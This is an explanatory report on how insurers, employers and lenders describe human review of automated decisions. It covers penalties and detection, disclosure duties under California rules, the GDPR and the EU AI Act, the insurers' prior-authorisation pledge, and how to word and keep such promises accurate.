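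Whether this happens depends on the revenue, costs and penalties involved. Suppose the sentence about specialists brings in $2 million a year, a real review costs $1.5 million, and approval in batches costs $100,000. Each year, the regulator has a 5 per cent chance of catching a false claim and a 1 per cent chance of wrongly penalising an honest company. The table shows the insurer's expected yearly gain, compared with saying nothing and letting the software decide.

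| What the insurer does | Penalty of $5 million | Penalty of $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Promises review and provides it | $450,000 | $100,000 |
| Promises review and approves in batches | $1,650,000 | A loss of $100,000 |
| Promises nothing | $0 | $0 |

With the smaller penalty, an insurer that cared only about money would lie. The larger penalty makes honesty the best choice, but only by a small margin. If the risk of a mistaken penalty rose from 1 to 2 per cent, an honest insurer would expect to lose $300,000 a year and would do better to stay silent. The worry that penalties discourage promises is therefore justified where penalties are large and regulators often misjudge what a company did.

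Lower penalties would make lying profitable again, but better detection would address both problems. If audits of review logs gave the regulator a 50 per cent chance of catching a false claim, even the $5 million penalty would cost the dishonest insurer $2.5 million a year on average, more than it gained. The honest insurer would keep its $450,000 and could use the same logs to defend itself.

Honest companies also gain when false promises disappear. If every insurer can claim that specialists review its decisions, customers have no reason to believe any of them, and an insurer that pays for real review can't recover the cost. The FTC observes that sellers have little incentive to misrepresent cheap, frequent purchases that customers can easily evaluate, because they need those customers to return. Human review isn't cheap, and patients rarely need it and can't watch it, so the market won't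 correct a false claim without help.

One reasonable complaint about the rules is that no American regulator has said how much a specialist must do before a company may call it a review. An insurer can reduce its risk of liability by describing what its doctors do, because customers are less likely to misunderstand "a doctor checks the main facts for about two minutes" than "a specialist reviews every decision". If a company would be embarrassed to print the first sentence, the second probably leads customers to believe that its doctors do more than they do.

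## What customers must be told, and how to word a promise

A company that doesn't mention human review is unlikely to make a false claim about it, but data protection law requires companies in California and the EU to tell people about certain automated decisions, with some information given in advance and some on request. The required disclosures cover the software more than the people who work with it, so most of what customers know about human review comes from companies' voluntary promises.

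### Before the decision

From January 2027, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) will require a "pre-use notice" from businesses that let software make high-stakes decisions. The business must show people the notice before or when it collects their data for this purpose. In it, the business must name the specific decision and explain how to opt out. If the business relies on an exception, it must either identify the exception or explain how to appeal. It must also explain in plain language, behind a link if necessary, what kinds of personal information affect the software's output and how the business uses that output.

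Marta's applicants might learn about her from the part on how the employer uses the output. Under the regulation, this part "may include", for example, whether the output is the only factor and the role of any human whose involvement falls short of the legal test. Her employer could write "A manager approves the ranked list" and reasonably argue that it had complied. Nothing clearly obliges it to add that the manager has one hour for 200 applications.

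If the employer believes that Marta's review passes the test, it sends no notice. In its response to public comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency explained that the rules address a "higher-risk use" of the technology, "which is one without human involvement". This sensibly limits the burden on businesses, but each business must first judge its own reviewers. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to in Britain wrongly believed that their managers made the decisions. A California employer that made the same mistake would give its applicants no notice to question.

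The GDPR works similarly. Under Articles 13 and 14, an organisation must tell people if it makes solely automated decisions covered by Article 22. It must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences for the person. It must do this when it collects the data, or generally within a month if it gets the data from someone else. The articles don't mention a reviewer, and an organisation whose staff really decide doesn't owe this explanation.

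### After the decision

Californians will also be able to ask how a business used the technology in their own case. The business must explain why it used the technology, the logic that produced an output about them, and how it used that output to reach the decision. It has 45 days to answer and can take another 45, according to National Law Review. The human role is again only an example of what the answer may include. If a business used the technology on someone more than four times in a year, as an employer that allocates shifts might, it can summarise the outputs instead of explaining each one.

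Ana probably couldn't use this right if she lived in California. In an example from the regulations, a woman files an insurance claim after a fire at her home. The state's insurance code covers the information in her claim, so the privacy law doesn't apply to it.

The EU's equivalent right comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, which the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The dispute began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. When CK asked why, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing that her credit was very good.

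An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, considered the agency's answer sufficient. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the next court thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check her own.

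The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a form she could understand. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A lender could, for example, tell a rejected borrower that it would have approved the loan if her income had been €200 a month higher.

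An explanation like this can be useful even if the software worked as intended. If Ana lived in the EU and learned that her insurer had used her age, diagnosis and procedure code, she would see that nobody had considered her stairs. But she could get a full account of the software without learning whether a doctor had glanced at the result. The right is also slow to enforce. The Court issued its judgment more than five years after the Austrian ruling, and CK's case then had to go back to Vienna.

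The AI Act closes one gap by covering software that only assists a human decision. Under Article 26(11), deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III must tell people that they are subject to one. Article 86 lets someone who has suffered a significant adverse decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Marta's applicants could therefore ask for an explanation even if she had read every application carefully. The notice duty starts in December 2027, and Article 86 depends on the same definition of high-risk systems, so people probably can't rely on it before then.

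### Learning that a person was involved, but not how much

| Duty | Does it apply if a person really decided? | Must the company describe the person's role? |
|---|---|---|
| California, pre-use notice | No | Mentioned only as an example |
| California, access on request | No | Mentioned only as an example |
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Generally no | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Yes | No |
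| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Not expressly, but the company must explain the software's role |

Under any of these duties, a company may tell a customer that an employee took part, but none expressly requires it to disclose how long the employee spent, what the employee read or how often employees change the result. Article 86 comes closest, because a company would struggle to explain the software's role without indicating what was left for a person to do. A deployer could still write "The system provided a recommendation, which a member of staff considered", but it is unclear whether a regulator would accept that.

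Companies can also withhold trade secrets, but the rules differ between the EU and California. Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian law that generally denied people access if it would expose a business secret. The Court of Justice ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must now give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. In California, a business's notices and answers may omit trade secrets and information that would weaken its defences against fraud, and the business doesn't have to submit either to anyone first.

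Neither exception should let a company hide much about human review. Under EU law, a trade secret must have commercial value because it is secret. A scoring formula may well qualify, and an insurer's total staffing costs might too, but a competitor would probably gain nothing from learning that a doctor spent two minutes on Ana's file.

### The insurers' pledge

Voluntary promises could fill this gap. In June 2025, dozens of American health insurers made six commitments about prior authorisation, in which a patient or doctor asks the insurer to approve care in advance. More than 50 companies had signed by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Health Insurers Move to Standardize Prior Authorization Process* (2026). One commitment concerns human review, and other people made it broader when they repeated it.

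Tuffin (2025), the head of the insurers' trade association AHIP, worded the promise carefully in a letter to state legislators, saying that any request participating insurers turn down on clinical grounds will "continue to be reviewed by medical professionals". CMS (2025), the federal Medicare agency, shortened this to a pledge to ensure that medical professionals "review all clinical denials". Roll Call (2025) reported that medical professionals would review "all coverage denials". That would include refusals over a missing form or an excluded service, so a patient who read only the news would expect more than the insurers had promised.

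The careful version also doesn't cover anything that happens after treatment. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* explains that an insurer may approve care in advance and later decide separately whether to pay for it. Cigna's PxDx process was used at this later stage, so it would not break the pledge even if it worked as that lawsuit alleges. Arizona's review requirement is broader and covers claims as well as prior authorisation requests, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

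KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026) describes how this gap can affect a patient. Jocelyn Austin's insurer, Independent Health, had signed the pledge and approved her stay at an addiction treatment centre. It then refused to pay, and the centre billed her more than $12,000. Her approval letters had warned that "authorization is not a guarantee of claim payment". The insurer said an outside consultant had confirmed its reasons, so someone apparently reviewed the refusal, but the pledge didn't require that review.

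The insurers promised "medical professionals", so a review by a nurse would be enough. They didn't specify what the nurse must read, or that the review must be finished before the patient receives the refusal. "Continue to be reviewed" suggests a review before the refusal, but an insurer that checked its refusals a week later could argue that it had kept the promise.

In the letter, Tuffin calls the review "a standard already in place", so by the insurers' own account this commitment changed nothing. It could still be valuable if it made an existing practice easier to check. But CMS can't enforce the pledge, according to Roll Call, and the "public dashboards" the CMS administrator had mentioned did not exist a year later. AHIP has published some results for the pledge as a whole, including an 11 per cent reduction in prior authorisations, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone read the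 refused requests. Some insurers have since backed away from parts of the pledge, though their reported objections concern technology and patients who change plans, not medical review.

### A lender, a hiring tool and a ride-hailing app

Klarna, a Swedish bank that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has been relatively open about its use of software. Its privacy notice has told customers that they can object to an automated credit decision and that an employee will then review it, along with any new information they send. This implies that nobody normally looks at an application before Klarna refuses it. The notice describes part of what the reviewer will see, but is less clear about what qualifies the employee to decide or how often objections succeed.

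Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants, and it has said that its tools don't make hiring decisions. That statement is about who is responsible, and it could be true even if no person ever read an application. Employers choose how to use the software, so Workday can't promise that a person decides unless it designs the product to require one or checks what employers do. Derek Mobley, an applicant who sued Workday, alleged that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Few applicants would expect a recruiter to be reading applications at that hour, but the timing doesn't prove that Workday's software rejected him, because the employer could have set a simple rule of its own.

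Uber replied to the Dutch fine by saying that it never automated permanent deactivations. The word "permanent" leaves out temporary suspensions, so software might already have stopped a driver from working before a person makes the permanent decision. The statement also doesn't establish what that person looked at, which was the weakness in Uber's defence in Amsterdam.

All three companies' wording may well be true, but customers could mistake some versions for a larger promise more easily than others. Klarna's is the hardest to mistake because Klarna states that an employee becomes involved after the refusal.

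### Five common phrases

Companies tend to describe human review in a few standard phrases. For each phrase, the table lists what an ordinary customer would probably infer, what must be true for that inference to be right, and which record would prove it.

| Phrase | What a customer would infer | What must be true | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human in the loop" | Someone considers my case before the decision | A person with authority to change the result considers each case first | For every case, who reviewed it, when, and what they opened |
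| "Final decisions are made by people" | Software advises, and a person weighs its advice | No decision takes effect without a person, and that person doesn't simply adopt the output | A complete log of decisions, with results from planted errors and blind rereading |
| "AI never denies a claim" | No software refused me | No model or automatic rule refuses claims, and no one approves its refusals unread | Every refusal, including partial ones, traced to the person who decided it and what they read |
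| "Every denial is reviewed by a clinician" | A nurse or doctor read my records before the refusal | This happens for all refusals, including administrative ones and those after treatment | The number of refusals matched to reviews by licensed staff, with times and pages opened |
| "You can ask for human review" | Someone new will look again and could change the result | The route is easy, and the reviewer has authority and considers new information in time to help | Requests, waiting times, reversals, and proof that the company carried them out |

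"AI never denies a claim" is the riskiest of the five, because "AI" and "denies" can mean different things to different people. A UnitedHealth spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the company doesn't use AI for "adverse coverage decisions", and a Cigna spokesperson said it isn't using AI to deny claims. Hospitals and doctors said the opposite. Both sides could be right about the same process if they disagreed about what counts as AI or as denying. Cigna maintains that PxDx isn't even an algorithm, for example, and a doctor might formally issue a refusal that software recommended.

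AHIP makes the safer claim that insurers don't use AI to deny requests automatically "based solely on algorithmic decision-making", according to Becker's' *How payers are 'embracing AI's benefits'*. That could be true even if a clinician nearly always follows the algorithm. Washington State now requires insurers to report what share of their prior authorisation refusals involved AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision*. The figure will help to test claims that software plays no part, but it won't show who decided. An insurer whose doctors carefully read every file after seeing a prediction could still report 100 per cent.

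"You can ask for human review" is the weakest promise and may be the easiest to keep. Attentive customers can also infer from it that perhaps no person has looked at their application yet, which is useful to know. A company could say this outright: "No one has reviewed your application. You can ask us to have someone do so."

### Rewriting Ana's brochure

Ana's insurer told her that medical professionals review its decisions. Suppose that its software approves most requests, and that a nurse or doctor now reads the notes before any refusal. It could print this instead:

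> Software approves most requests for rehabilitation without anyone reading them. Before we refuse any part of your stay, a nurse or doctor reads your clinical notes and can approve the stay in full. They don't usually call you or your clinic, so ask your doctor to write down anything at home that could slow your recovery, such as stairs. If we refuse, you can ask a doctor who wasn't involved to look again, and we will keep paying until that doctor decides.

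An auditor could check each of these commitments against the insurer's records. The passage covers partial refusals, which matters because the insurer approved only 14 of Ana's 21 days. It also states what the reviewer won't do, which may be the most valuable part for Ana because she could have asked her doctor to mention the fourth floor before anyone made a decision.

Promising to keep paying during an appeal is expensive. If a day in the clinic costs $1,000 and a second review takes three days, the insurer spends $3,000 on every appeal that fails. The insurer could reasonably leave that promise out, but it should then tell patients that they may have to pay for those days themselves.

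A precise promise can be short enough for the front page of a brochure, where probably nobody will read 80 words about a review process. "A nurse or doctor reads your notes before we refuse rehabilitation" takes 11 words and covers the decision, the timing, the reviewer and the material. The other details can go on the next page, as long as nothing there contradicts the promise.

The passage leaves out review time because such a figure goes out of date quickly. The insurer could publish one separately with its dates, for example "From January to June 2026, our reviewers spent a median of 11 minutes on each refusal". With the dates, customers can read the figure as a measurement of that period rather than a claim the insurer would have to keep true every day.

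### When a true sentence stops being true

A promise of human review can be accurate when a company writes it and become false later, even if the wording never changes. Suppose a lender promises that a person carefully considers every application before refusing it. Its four reviewers have 500 hours a month between them for 2,500 likely refusals, or 12 minutes per application. If the number of refusals grows by 5 per cent a month and the lender hires nobody, the reviewers will have less than seven minutes per application after a year and less than four after two. Because nobody decides to weaken the review, it may not occur to anyone to revisit the promise on the website.

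A new model can immediately change the reviewers' work. It might refuse twice as many applicants, which halves the time reviewers have for each one. It might also summarize every application, and reviewers might start reading the summary instead of the application. Their average time could stay at 12 minutes even though the promise that "a person reads your application" was no longer true. The lender would notice this only if it logged which documents reviewers opened.

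Some changes are planned years ahead. When the insurers announced their pledge, a Medicare official said that more than half of prior authorisations still relied on paper, and that staff handled them by phone or fax. The insurers aim to answer at least 80 per cent of electronic approvals in real time in 2027, if the request includes all the clinical documents. An insurer may truthfully tell customers today that its staff look at most requests, but have to remove that statement next year, even if its patients are better off.

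Staffing cuts are harder to spot from outside. If the lender cut two of its four reviewers, the other two would have six minutes for each of the original 2,500 cases. An insurer that replaced its doctors with nurses would break a promise that a doctor reviews every refusal. If the promise was a term of the policy, the insurer could not simply withdraw it halfway through the year.

California's rules require a business to update its risk assessment, an internal document that weighs a use of personal data against its dangers, within 45 days of a material change. A change is material if it makes a safeguard less effective, so halving a team that hears appeals could qualify. The assessment must also record what the business tells consumers, and the regulator can demand a copy within 30 days. The regulator could then compare the promise with the safeguard. But consumer law gives no similar grace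 period for correcting a false statement on a website.

A cut can also bring a business under these rules for the first time. Once the lender's reviewers no longer have time to analyse each case, the software has in effect replaced them, and the lender owes its applicants a pre-use notice and must do a risk assessment. The lender could easily overlook this change, because it would still employ reviewers and they would still be clicking through cases.

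The best protection is to decide, when writing the promise, what would make it false. The lender could set a minimum time per case and list the documents reviewers must open, then have one manager check that reviewers meet both standards, every week and after every software update. If reviews fell below either standard, the lender would hold new refusals until someone had read them properly. If the backlog kept growing, the manager would need the authority to hire staff or withdraw the promise.

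The check also has to examine the practice that the sentence describes. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Parduhn, November 2026) reported that UnitedHealth's latest internal review found minor problems with how the company develops the medical policies that inform its coverage decisions, but didn't evaluate how staff apply them. Such an audit could support a statement that the company writes its criteria carefully, but not a statement that clinicians decide each case.

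If a lender deletes a promise of human review from its website, customers who have already read the promise may still rely on it. A borrower who applied in March because the website said a person would consider her application may not look at it again before the lender refuses her in May. The lender should write to her before the refusal to explain that software will now decide, so that she can ask for a person to decide instead or apply elsewhere.
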